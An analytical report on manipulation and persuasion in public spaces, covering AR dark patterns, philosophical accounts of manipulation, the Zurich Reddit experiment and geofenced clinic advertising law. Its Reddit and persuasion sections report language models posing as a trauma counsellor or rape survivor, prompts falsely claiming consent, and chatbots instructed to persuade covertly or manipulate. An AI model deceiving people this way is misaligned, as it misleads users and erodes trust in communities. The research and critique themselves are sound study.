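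Two studies have tried to fill this gap in the evidence by simulating streets. In *The Dark Side of Augmented Reality*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023) used virtual reality to imitate glasses that overlay graphics on the real world. They found that manipulative designs worked there too, and that using touch to draw attention, which they call "haptic grabbing", could influence where people moved. They simulated the street partly because testing manipulative designs on real people outdoors would have broken their university's research rules. Those rules help to explain why there is so little evidence, since the people best able to measure these effects in public are often not allowed to, and companies that do measure them tend to publish sales figures.

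More recently, Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios*, showed 74 people 13 videos of a walk through a German shopping street as it might look through such glasses. Twelve of the videos included one of four dark patterns, attached to a restaurant, a pair of shoes or a person. All four patterns made viewers less comfortable, less willing to use the glasses and more inclined to resist. People reacted especially strongly when the glasses covered someone's face until they registered, and when the glasses slipped a product into their shopping basket. Because viewers were giving opinions on videos that showed the whole trick, the results don't show what people would do in the street, where they might not notice it.

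### Hidden, careless or misleading

The autonomy-based account needs a definition of control over one's own decisions. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe an autonomous person as someone who can deliberate and act on her conclusions, and who acts for reasons she would accept as her own if she thought about them. Manipulation interferes with both, because it leads her to act for somebody else's purposes while she thinks they are hers.

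They define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. Persuasion, in their narrower sense, appeals openly to a person's judgement. Coercion removes a person's acceptable options, but she knows it is happening, as a robber's victim does. Someone who has fallen for manipulation does not know how the influence worked and could not easily have found out.

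This definition separates cases that a consent-based account would treat alike. The commuter does not know why she saw a mortgage advertisement, so the targeting is hidden. But being in her late thirties is not a weakness, and if the advertisement states its terms fairly, she can judge them as well as anyone. On this view she has not been manipulated, although somebody has analysed her face without permission. The screen that offers a loan to someone who looks distressed does count as manipulation on this view, because it uses a weakness that the person doesn't know it has detected.

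The earlier version of the Calgary display is a difficult case for this definition. The screen becomes more insistent when people ignore it, but it does so openly, so it cannot be manipulative under this definition. Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology based in the Netherlands, objects to the definition more generally in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022). A friend can make someone feel guilty until she gives in, even if she sees exactly what he is doing. Klenk thinks manipulators all choose a method because it works and don't care whether it shows the other person any reason to do what they want.

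Klenk's account describes a shaking book well. Wang and colleagues chose the movement because it attracts the eye, and a shopper can't learn from it whether the book is worth reading. The account also fits software that learns by trial and error, like the systems that keep whichever advertisement holds people's attention longest. An investigator could see from the operator's records what the software was set to maximise, and would not need to establish what it intended.

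Klenk's account covers too much. It would count most posters as manipulative, because advertisers use an attractive face or a bright colour without caring whether it gives anybody a reason to buy. Klenk can fairly reply that manipulation is often trivial and that the law need not ban everything manipulative. But a regulator would then need a test beyond carelessness to separate a cheerful poster from the loan screen.

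Robert Noggle, an American philosopher, offers an alternative, which he first set out in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). On his view, to manipulate someone is to try to make her go wrong by getting her to believe something false, want something she has no good reason to want, or feel an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. He later extended this to attention, since a person can also go wrong by giving something more weight than it deserves. Nagging also counts as manipulation on this view, because it can wear someone down until she acts against her better judgement.

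Noggle's account explains why larger type on a pharmacy screen is not manipulative, even if the customer doesn't know that a camera prompted it: the type helps her to read. It also explains what is acceptable about Amnesty's bus stop, where the delay before the switch lets people see that the happy picture is false. By contrast, an ordinary bait and switch works only if the customer stays mistaken until she has paid, or at least until leaving feels like a waste of effort.

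In Noggle's original account, an influencer manipulates someone by trying to lead them away from what the influencer himself regards as the right belief, desire or emotion. A doctor who gives sincere but mistaken advice is therefore not a manipulator, but neither is a salesman who sincerely believes that everyone needs a second mortgage. Software has no opinion about what people should attend to, so the test has to apply to the operator, who could always claim to believe in the product. An objective standard would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to decide how much attention a commuter ought to pay to a book advertisement.

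For displays and robots, Noggle's test seems the most useful of the three, supplemented by the other two. It covers open pressure, which Susser and his co-authors leave out, and excludes most of the harmless advertising that Klenk's account includes. Hidden influence is still worse than open influence of the same kind, because people cannot resist what they have not noticed. An operator's indifference to whether people understand a message is also good evidence that it would accept their being misled.

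European law already tends to use autonomy as its standard. Brenncke (2023), in *Regulating Dark Patterns*, argues that the EU's rules on dark patterns judge them by their effect on autonomous decisions, but that scholars still lack a robust framework for doing so. His own proposal starts from the idea that information enables consumers to make an informed decision. That is a sensible starting point for a website but much less useful in a station, where Huang and colleagues thought people were unlikely to be reading even a few sentences in full.

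### A claim over one's own attention

These theories mostly concern what people come to believe, want or do, and a passer-by may do nothing. More than 97% of people walked past the bedding store's robot without stopping, even when it stood on its stand. If a commuter looks up at a shaking book and then continues to her train, she has made her own decision about the book, but the display has still taken a moment of attention she was trying to give to something else.

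Some writers think this can be wrong in itself. The legal scholar Jasper Tran proposed a right to refuse other people's demands for attention in *The Right to Attention* (2016). The philosopher Bartek Chomanski links such a right to mental integrity in *Mental Integrity in the Attention Economy* (2023). The basic argument is that people have limited attention and need it for everything else they do, including making up their minds. Someone who repeatedly redirects their attention has some control over what they think about, even if their opinions never change.

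A right over one's attention could rule out a machine that singles someone out and keeps trying to engage them, while still allowing the ordinary distractions of public life, such as buskers, shop windows, crying children and ambulances. A right against all of these would be absurd, but the right need not extend that far. People also have a right not to be handled by strangers, and few people would say that being jostled on a crowded train violates it.

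The objection that so little is at stake is harder to answer. One glance takes a second or two, and a court would be right not to award damages for it. But commuters pass the same screens twice a day for years, and advertisers pay for glances because they add up. This is a stronger argument for a general rule about what displays may do than for individual lawsuits.

Free speech is the most serious difficulty, since any speaker has to get people's attention first. Justice Harlan relied on people being able to refuse by averting their eyes, but the Calgary prototype responded to people looking away by trying again to get their attention.

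This suggests that once a person has turned away from a display, it should not respond by trying to regain her attention, which is a much narrower claim than a general right to attention. Speakers could still put up whatever posters they liked. Wang and colleagues came close to accepting this claim when they limited their display to one attempt at regaining attention, though the claim would rule out that attempt too. They thought one attempt was too unobtrusive to interrupt anybody, which may be true of one screen but is less convincing for a corridor with twenty.

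An operator could comply without asking anyone for consent or detecting who has objected. A screen with no camera already complies. An inspector could check a display by walking past it, looking away and seeing what it did. Nobody would have to prove that the display changed what people bought, which trials so far suggest would be difficult.

The claim would not protect a commuter whose gaze a display held from the start, even if the display misled her about the mortgage. It would also have made little difference at the bedding store, where many of the people who stopped were children who may not have wanted to turn away.

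## The Reddit experiment: AI persuaders among people who had not been told

University rules usually stop researchers from testing manipulation on people who have not agreed to it. In November 2024, a team at the University of Zurich began such a test anyway on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Members post opinions there, and others try to change their minds. A poster whose view shifts awards the reply a "delta", the mathematical symbol for change. For four months, the team used accounts that looked like those of ordinary members to post replies written by language models.

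### How the accounts worked

The team described its procedure in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software selected new posts that needed no knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the team used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it had trained further on comments that had won deltas. The software drafted 16 replies to each post, another model judged them in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes.

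404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions to the model that did the guessing. In them, the team falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent". The programmer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes another prompt, in which the team told the models not to lie about facts but allowed them to make up a persona. One account posed as a trauma counsellor and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A third described being the victim of statutory rape at 15.

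In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments and checked samples by hand. About 43% of the comments claimed an identity or experience, such as a profession or an illness, and 46% were labelled as referring to the identity of the person they were answering. The 46% figure probably overstates how often the replies were personal, because the published examples include general remarks about teenagers and American tourists. The released comments do not show which condition produced them, so Jaidka and Ahmed could not tell whether the models invented more identities when given a profile.

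### What the success rates show

The team reported that 18.0% of personalised replies won a delta, against 16.8% of generic ones and 9.0% of community-aligned ones, while the rate for human commenters was 2.7%. By these figures, the AI replies won deltas three to six times as often as people did, and most press coverage reported that comparison.

The comparison between the AI conditions is the sounder one, because the team assigned posts to them at random. Personalised replies succeeded just 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones, and the 95% confidence intervals (13% to 25% for personalised, 12% to 23% for generic) overlap almost completely. With 478 posts across three conditions, the experiment could have missed a real benefit of several points. But the profile made no detectable difference to how persuasive the written replies were. Its attributes were much like those that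 a billboard's software guesses from a face, with politics and location added.

The generic replies were also tailored in a more important way, because the models had read the Reddit user's opinion and the reasons for it and could respond to those reasons. A camera cannot provide comparable information about a commuter.

The comparison with human commenters is much weaker. The team did not assign posts to humans, who chose when to reply and how much effort to make, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. Human commenters could also choose subjects they knew about, which would have helped them. The team counted a human comment as successful if it led to a delta anywhere in the discussion below it, which was generous. It said that its results held after allowing for how quickly the accounts replied. The personalised replies also did better than 98% of practised members, who had each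 won at least 30 deltas before, so low effort by casual commenters does not explain the whole gap.

Deleted posts are a bigger problem, because the team dropped every post that was later deleted, more than half of the 1,061 the accounts had replied to. People who delete their posts may be less interested in changing their minds, so dropping their posts may have raised the success rate. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. That is less than half the headline rate for personalised replies, but still well above 2.7%. It is not a corrected figure, since it may include comments that hardly anyone could see.

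A delta is also an uncertain measure of persuasion. In the discussion that the team used to illustrate its method, the poster awards one for help in considering factors he had ignored, which falls short of changing his mind. Nobody asked the posters a month later what they thought. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, criticise the team for not controlling for bots and trolls among the other users. If some of the "human" commenters were using AI, the baseline was not purely human.

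The invented identities are the most serious problem with the result. The models could argue as trauma counsellors, which an honest member who had never been one could not do. The team had no condition in which the models couldn't invent identities, so nobody can separate the effect of good arguments on the success rates from the effect of false testimony.

### The complaint, the defence and the unpublished paper

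The researchers told the forum's moderators in March 2025, once the experiment was over. The volunteer moderators told the members on 26 April, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They said they would have refused permission because the forum bans undisclosed AI, and they objected to the false identities and the profiling. They also said the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" that the university's ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones without consulting it again. They asked the university to advise against publication, apologise publicly, review how the study had won approval, and make researchers get moderators' permission in future.

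The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. That method is safer, but it cannot measure whether a model's reply changes the original poster's mind.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment. In a statement quoted in The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), they said that studies with consent cannot show how people behave when they are "unaware of persuasive attempts", as they would be if a malicious group were persuading them. They also said a team member had reviewed every comment. However, the team's plan, which Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*, allowed the review to happen shortly after a comment was posted, so forum members could have read a harmful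 comment before any researcher did.

Their point about awareness is serious, and it applies to commuters as well as Reddit users. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Washington Post that deception can be justified in research of high social value. But the need for secrecy does not explain why an AI account posed as a rape survivor, since the team could have concealed the use of AI and still told the models not to invent a past. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), said that taking part in a study is a service to the researchers, so people are entitled to know about the risks even when they are low.

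According to Swissinfo, the university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four related studies. It called this one "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The recommendations were not binding, and the researchers did not follow them. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review. It also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that the paper's insights were too valuable to justify suppressing it.

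Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calling the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the team. The researchers had at first refused the moderators' request not to publish, but agreed after the public reaction. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) notes that, as a result, experts will probably never fully assess the findings. Neither the university's investigation nor Reddit's demands seem to have led to any public outcome.

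The people who argued with the accounts may have come to little harm, but the forum may have suffered more. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research laboratory on online communities at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A test that covered only harm to the people who posted would miss any harm to the forum.

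### Where a forum resembles a street

In the University of Lucerne's *University of Zurich Provokes With AI Posts*, the theologian and ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger condemned the experiment as manipulation of people "in a public space". Comparing the forum to a public space is fair in several ways. Members were there for their own purposes and had not chosen to deal with the system assessing them. The software based its guesses on what they had left in plain view, as a camera-based system does. Although it wrote each personalised reply for one person, everyone else in the discussion could read it, as a crowd can see an advertisement chosen for one of its members. The experiment did not measure the effect on those other readers.

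People came to r/changemyview to have their views challenged. Unlike commuters, they had agreed to persuasion, but only by other people under the forum's rules. Similarly, a chess player who enters a tournament accepts that he may lose, but not to an opponent secretly using a computer. The members' consent therefore did not cover the team's undisclosed use of AI, even though they were far more willing to listen than people on a station concourse.

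Members also had time to consider the argument. The median comment in Jaidka and Ahmed's collection is 226 words long, which takes about a minute to read, and the original poster could answer it, ignore it or close the page. The deception was also different. Members believed that they were hearing from a person with relevant experience, whereas a commuter knows that a screen is a machine but doesn't know that it selected its message by analysing her appearance.

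The Zurich success rates are a poor guide to how well a screen could persuade passers-by, because they were measured on people who chose to read long arguments, some of which relied on made-up personal histories.

### How persuasive AI is in conversation

Better experiments have since confirmed the team's general claim that AI can be more persuasive than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, all of whom had agreed to take part but did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something neutral, leading AI models moved them by about 14 points, ordinary people by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters,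 including four world champions, by 8.3. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a professional fundraiser.

The AI was more persuasive mainly because it could say more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very closely how persuasive it was, better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

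Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who would not opt into one may respond differently, and this caveat applies to passers-by.

### Persuasion that stays hidden

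*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. The researchers built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who first used it for a month. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unaltered assistant, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

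The single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034. In a ballot on the payment, the conversation would have shifted the vote by about 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The assistant found an opening for its hidden argument in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw the subject mentioned. Even those who received the argument changed their views much less than people in the open conversation. The hidden passages were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open one. Participants in the hidden conversations were also slightly more likely than others to find the assistant biased, and less willing to recommend it.

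Their method also partly answers the Zurich team. Participants knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, but not when or on what subject. They were therefore not completely unaware, and people who expect persuasion may resist it. But the method shows that researchers can study hidden influence over many weeks without deceiving people about whether they are in an experiment.

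Hidden persuasion was much more effective when people were shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the share of a participant's guesses about promoted books that were right. Participants who noticed no bias were scored as zero.

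| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By the same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

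The labels and the warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. This makes it seem less likely that a notice on a screen will protect passers-by, since these shoppers had time to read it and a reason to care. Knowing that somebody has paid for a recommendation does not help a shopper judge whether the book is any good, and the chatbot still described the books.

Hiding the persuasion cut its effect by about half, reducing the chatbot's lead over the search page from 38.8 percentage points to 18.3. Velez and colleagues also found hidden persuasion weaker than open persuasion, though their two groups also differed in how much argument they received. An operator may therefore have to give up some influence to keep the persuasion unnoticed. The operator has good reason to accept that loss if hidden persuasion still nearly doubles sales of the sponsored product.

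When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, only about 5% of participants in the persuasion conditions switched from keeping their book to taking a dollar. Either most of them were happy with their choice or a dollar was too little to make them reconsider. The book was free, so we can infer little from this result about expensive commitments such as a mortgage.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

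*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far people's beliefs and actions changed. In the Google DeepMind study, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, money or health with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in some conversations. In others, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. The result suggests that regulators cannot reliably judge how much damage a message is likely to do by counting the manipulative techniques in it.

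Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of persuading someone in a way that disrespects their reasoning, which occurs even if the attempt fails, from the harm of the outcome. An inspector who finds a dozen tricks in a talking screen's script has good evidence of a harmful process but not of a harmful outcome. Similarly, Jaidka and Ahmed found that many of the Reddit comments encouraged mental short cuts, such as judging how common something is from one vivid case, but this doesn't show that the short cuts won the deltas.

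### Profile, argument and length of contact

"Personalised AI persuasion" combines several things whose effects these experiments partly separate. Knowing who someone is seems to add little or only modestly to persuasiveness. The Zurich comparison found no detectable benefit. Akbulut and colleagues describe the wider research as conflicting: a 2024 study by Matz and others found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and an earlier study by Hackenburg's team found only small effects. The benefit of targeting may also depend on the subject. Velez and colleagues cite an experiment in which targeted and untargeted messages both moved opinion on basic income, but only targeted messages clearly moved opinion on an immigration policy.

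The amount of argument matters much more than having a profile, at least in written conversation. Limiting the AI's messages to human length and speed removed 4.2 of its 14 points, a larger difference than any the Zurich team found between having a profile and not having one. In the bookshop, the large increase came when the chatbot began to argue for a book instead of just listing it first. It could also respond to what each shopper said she liked, so tailoring may account for some of the increase.

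Third, the evidence is weakest for repeated contact over a long period. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the effect did not clearly grow from week to week. People whose habits gave the assistant the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. However, the difference was only about two conversations instead of one, which is far less contact than passing a screen every working day for a year.

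### A contact of a few seconds

People who look at a public display at all do so for about two seconds, long enough to read about eight words at an ordinary speed. That is enough for one claim, whereas the AI made about 37 checkable claims in an average conversation with Hackenburg's participants. Nor is there time for a passer-by to object and get a reply. The mechanism that best explains AI's advantage over people is therefore absent, and the results from long conversations give no reason to expect a large effect on a commuter's opinions.

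The brief mentions in Velez and colleagues' experiment are the closest of these results to a passing contact, and they had little effect. But they were several times longer than a glance allows, and they came from an assistant that people had used for weeks. The bookshop search page is another rough parallel, because it gave certain products a better position without arguing for them. Sponsored books did no better than chance would predict. Neither result settles the matter for advertising, because a reminder to buy milk doesn't have to change anybody's mind and so can work in two seconds.

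A talking screen or robot could draw passers-by into conversation, but only if they stop. At the Japanese bedding store, the most successful arrangement stopped about 2.5% of passers-by. If each of them had then had a conversation as persuasive as those in Hackenburg's experiments, the average shift across all passers-by would have been about a third of a point on the 100-point scale. That estimate is generous, since few shoppers would stay for 14 minutes and many of those who stopped were children. The average also doesn't show the effect on the few who do stop, who could be lonely, confused or short of money.

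No public experiment appears to have shown passers-by the same advertisement for a few seconds, with and without tailoring, and then measured what they believe or buy. These studies also do not show whether a guess made from a person's face makes an advertisement more persuasive, whether hundreds of short exposures add up, or whether a notice beside the screen changes anything. Sales figures alone could not answer these questions, because matching products to people who already want them can increase sales by itself. A fair trial would have to keep the product the same and vary only how the screen presents it to different people. It would also need to follow those people afterwards, which is difficult without identifying them or asking for their consent.

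## Phone advertisements aimed at people in clinics

An advertiser who can recognise the phones of passers-by can keep reaching them for weeks after they walk on. In 2015 Copley Advertising, a one-man firm in Brookline, Massachusetts, did this for two clients that wanted pregnant women to consider alternatives to abortion. The clients were Bethany Christian Services, an evangelical adoption and pregnancy counselling agency, and RealOptions, a network of centres in California that counsel against abortion.

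Copley's owner, John Flynn, set up geofences around reproductive health clinics in New York, Columbus, Richmond, St. Louis and Pittsburgh. A geofence is a virtual boundary that triggers advertisements on the phones inside it. Associated Press (2017) reported that Flynn also targeted methadone clinics, which treat opioid addiction. Copley tagged each phone that entered a geofence, and the advertisements could then appear in the phone's apps and browser for up to 30 days. *The Data Broker Caught Running Anti-Abortion Ads* (Sherman, 2022) quotes the later settlement, which describes the targets as "abortion-minded women" in or near clinic waiting rooms.

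The headlines included "Pregnancy Help", "You Have Choices" and "You're Not Alone". Anyone who tapped one reached a page about pregnancy options and could chat live with a Bethany "pregnancy support specialist". Some women may have welcomed information about adoption. But none of these headlines showed that the sender opposed abortion, and a woman in a clinic's waiting room could easily have taken "Pregnancy Help" for something the clinic offered.

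MediaPost's *Company Settles Probe Over Geotargeted Anti-Abortion Ads* reports that Flynn's sales presentation priced one campaign at $8,000. Fortune (2016) repeats Copley's claim that one client had reached 800,000 women aged 18 to 24, of whom 2,000, or one in 400, clicked. The 800,000 figure looks too high for visitors to clinics in five cities, so it may include repeat showings or people who were never near a clinic. Neither figure measures whether anyone changed her mind about an abortion.

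### The Massachusetts settlement

Maura Healey, the Massachusetts attorney general, announced a settlement with Copley in April 2017. Flynn had told her office that he could tag every phone entering or leaving the nearly 700 Planned Parenthood clinics in the country. He had not geofenced any clinics in Massachusetts, and Healey wanted to stop him before he did.

She relied on Chapter 93A, the state's consumer protection law, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in business. Her office argued that such a campaign would intrude on people's private medical affairs, or gather or spread private facts about their health, without their knowledge or consent. This argument does not depend on what the advertisements were for, so it would apply equally to a pram shop that used the same tags.

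The case ended without a trial when Copley gave the attorney general a written promise called an "assurance of discontinuance". The Massachusetts Legislature's *Assurance of discontinuance of unlawful method or practice* allows the attorney general to accept such a promise instead of suing. Flynn promised not to use geofencing in or within 250 feet of any medical centre in the state to infer anything about a person's health. The promise covered hospitals and family planning clinics but not pharmacies in shops, so it would not have protected a woman buying a pregnancy test in one.

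Flynn denied any wrongdoing and said the state had singled him out for his clients' political message. Healey's legal argument would apply to any message, but she might not have pursued the pram shop. Because the parties settled, no judge ruled on his free-speech defence or her reading of the law.

### How a phone's location reaches an advertiser

Copley needed no equipment at the clinics, unlike JCDecaux at La Défense. Many phones already report their location through ordinary apps.

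An app developer usually starts the process by adding ready-made code from an advertising company to an app in return for a share of the revenue. Clym's *Court case on InMarket Media* reproduces allegations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, that more than 300 apps from other developers contained such code from InMarket, and that people had downloaded those apps onto over 390 million devices since 2017. When someone opens such an app, the phone asks whether the app may use her location. If she agrees, the advertising company's code also receives her latitude and longitude.

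A data broker can then buy the coordinates and sell them on. The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint* against the Idaho broker Kochava describes records that combine a place and time with a mobile advertising ID, which the phone's operating system assigns so that companies can recognise the device. An advertising firm tags the IDs whose coordinates fall inside its geofences. When an app on one of those phones next has space for an advertisement, the firm can recognise the ID and show its client's message. The firm doesn't need to know the owner's name, although the FTC alleged that Kochava also sold data linking the IDs to individuals.

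Suppose a woman allowed a weather app to use her location last year because she wanted a local forecast. Her permission is good evidence that she agreed to let the app locate her, but very weak evidence that she agreed to let a stranger identify her as a clinic patient and send her messages about it for a month. She did not know anyone was asking her to agree to that, so her permission fails Simmons's first condition for consent. If she switches off location after seeing the advertisement, advertisers may still be able to target her using the tag already attached to her ID.

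The app's developer may not know about the location sharing either. EFF, an American digital-rights group, found several advertising packages for Android that share location by default once the app has permission to use it. Developers who don't check the settings can share their users' movements by accident, much as the University of Waterloo had face detection on its campus without knowing it.

Loeb &amp; Loeb's *Geofencing to track consumers raises regulators concerns* (2017) contrasts Copley with the pharmacy chain CVS, which sends rewards to customers' phones as they walk into its shops. Those customers have installed CVS's own app and can see who is contacting them and why, which is much closer to real agreement.

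### Federal orders on location data

Before the Copley settlement, the FTC had already charged the advertising company InMobi with collecting the locations of millions of people, including children, without their consent. In 2016 InMobi agreed to pay $950,000 over the charges, as Cooley's *FTC Settles First Enforcement Action Against Mobile Advertising Company* (2016) reports.

The Kochava case shows how hard it can be to rely on harm instead. The FTC sued the data broker in August 2022 for selling data that could reveal visits to places such as clinics, churches and domestic violence shelters. In May 2023 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not alleged that the sales created a "significant risk" of concrete harm, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. The FTC rewrote its complaint, and the case settled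 in May 2026, again without a trial.

Willkie (2026) explains that an order now allows Kochava to sell or share sensitive location data only if the person has given express consent and the data are used to provide something she directly requested. The second condition matters more for persuasion, because a patient does not request an advertisement by clicking "allow". The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the order also rules out consent obtained through an interface that undermines people's choices. But the order binds only Kochava and the subsidiary that took over its data business, and it restricts what they do with the data, not what an advertiser may put in a message.

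### Bans on geofencing health facilities

Washington State took a more direct approach. The Washington State Legislature's *Geofence restrictions* (2023) make it unlawful to put a geofence around anyone who provides in-person health care if the purpose is to identify or track patients, collect data about their health, or send them messages about their health data or health care. The ban extends 2,000 feet from the building, eight times the distance in the Massachusetts settlement. Hunton's *New Washington State Geofencing Ban Set to Take Effect in July* (2023) adds that the law defines health care very broadly.

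The section makes no exception for people who have consented. As with New Zealand's limit on inference, nobody has to opt out, and a company can't defend itself by citing permission someone gave a weather app. The rule about messages is also unusual because it restricts a combination of place, method and subject. It treats both sides of the abortion debate alike, which partly answers Flynn's complaint.

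New York adopted its own ban in the same year. Its General Business Law forbids anyone but a health care facility itself from geofencing the facility to deliver digital advertisements, build consumer profiles or infer consumers' health. New York's rule on advertisements is broader than Washington's because it covers advertisements on any subject.

EFF argues that protecting only certain places is not enough. A broker can follow a phone to the edge of a protected zone, pick it up again when it leaves, and guess where it has been. Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia have instead banned the sale of precise location data wherever it is collected. These bans cover data collected just outside a protected zone, but a large platform that collects location data through its own apps can still use it to target advertisements without selling it. Washington's ban applies to such platforms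 as well, so the two kinds of law work better together.

### California and outdoor advertising in late 2026

A 2025 California law, A.B. 45, bans geofencing around in-person health care. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the ban covers tracking people who seek, receive or provide care, collecting their personal information, and sending them notifications or advertisements related to that information or to health care. The California Assembly's analysis lists a civil penalty of $25,000 per violation and an exception that lets a facility geofence its own site to provide necessary care.

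Elsewhere in the state, people still have to opt out themselves. The legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would have stopped businesses from selling or sharing sensitive personal information, including precise location, even with consent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 27 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1542* (2026). He cited the existing right to opt out and the bill's breadth, as the Out of Home Advertising Association of America explained in Digital Signage Today's *Keeping up with California* (2026).

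The association advised its members to keep watching such laws as they adopt more sophisticated ways to measure audiences and connect billboards with other advertising. A billboard company might, for example, use phone data to identify people who pass a screen opposite a hospital and then advertise to them on their phones. It would risk breaking A.B. 45 if it drew a geofence around the hospital to find patients. The geofencing ban does not apply to a poster opposite the entrance reading "You Have Choices", although every arriving patient would see it.

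### Places that make people vulnerable

These bans are based on the idea that a place can make anyone vulnerable. The EU AI Act ties vulnerability to age, disability or social or economic situation, but a wealthy, healthy-looking 40-year-old lawyer can also be frightened in a cancer clinic. She may be tired, waiting for results and about to make a decision she can't reverse. A ban that covers the whole building protects her without anyone having to find out how she feels.

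A patient in a waiting room has little else to look at. In the Ponemon Sullivan Report's *Trying to avoid a heart attack, Instagram attacked me with ads*, a patient describes spending much of his time in a waiting room trying and failing to make health advertisements disappear from his phone. He could have put the phone away, but he would have been the only person in the room not looking at one. He did not know whether Instagram had targeted him using his location, his searches or just his age.

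Scaturro and Zenda (2026) report in *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* that Chris McQueen, who had leukaemia, saw advertisements for juice cleanses and "natural" cancer treatments during visits to the oncologist. The timing suggests that advertisers used location data but doesn't prove it. Even if they didn't, a patient who believes such an advertisement may give up a treatment that works. HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, applies to hospitals but does not cover the location data that phones send from inside them.

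A hospital can refuse to hang a poster for juice cleanses, but it cannot control which advertisements appear on its patients' phones. This is a good reason to restrict geofencing in particular.

The case for making hospitals protected places is the strongest, although the rule also covers porters, visitors and delivery workers. The case for courts is nearly as strong. A tenant waiting for an eviction hearing has to stay, is probably anxious, and may find it hard to refuse an expensive loan advertised on her phone ten minutes before her case. Lawyers and jurors are in much less danger, but they would lose little if lenders could not target them there.

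Schools are different because children's vulnerability comes mainly from their age, so they are also vulnerable in other places, such as the park or the bus stop. Protecting schools still shields many children without requiring anyone's date of birth. The Kochava order lists schools as sensitive locations.

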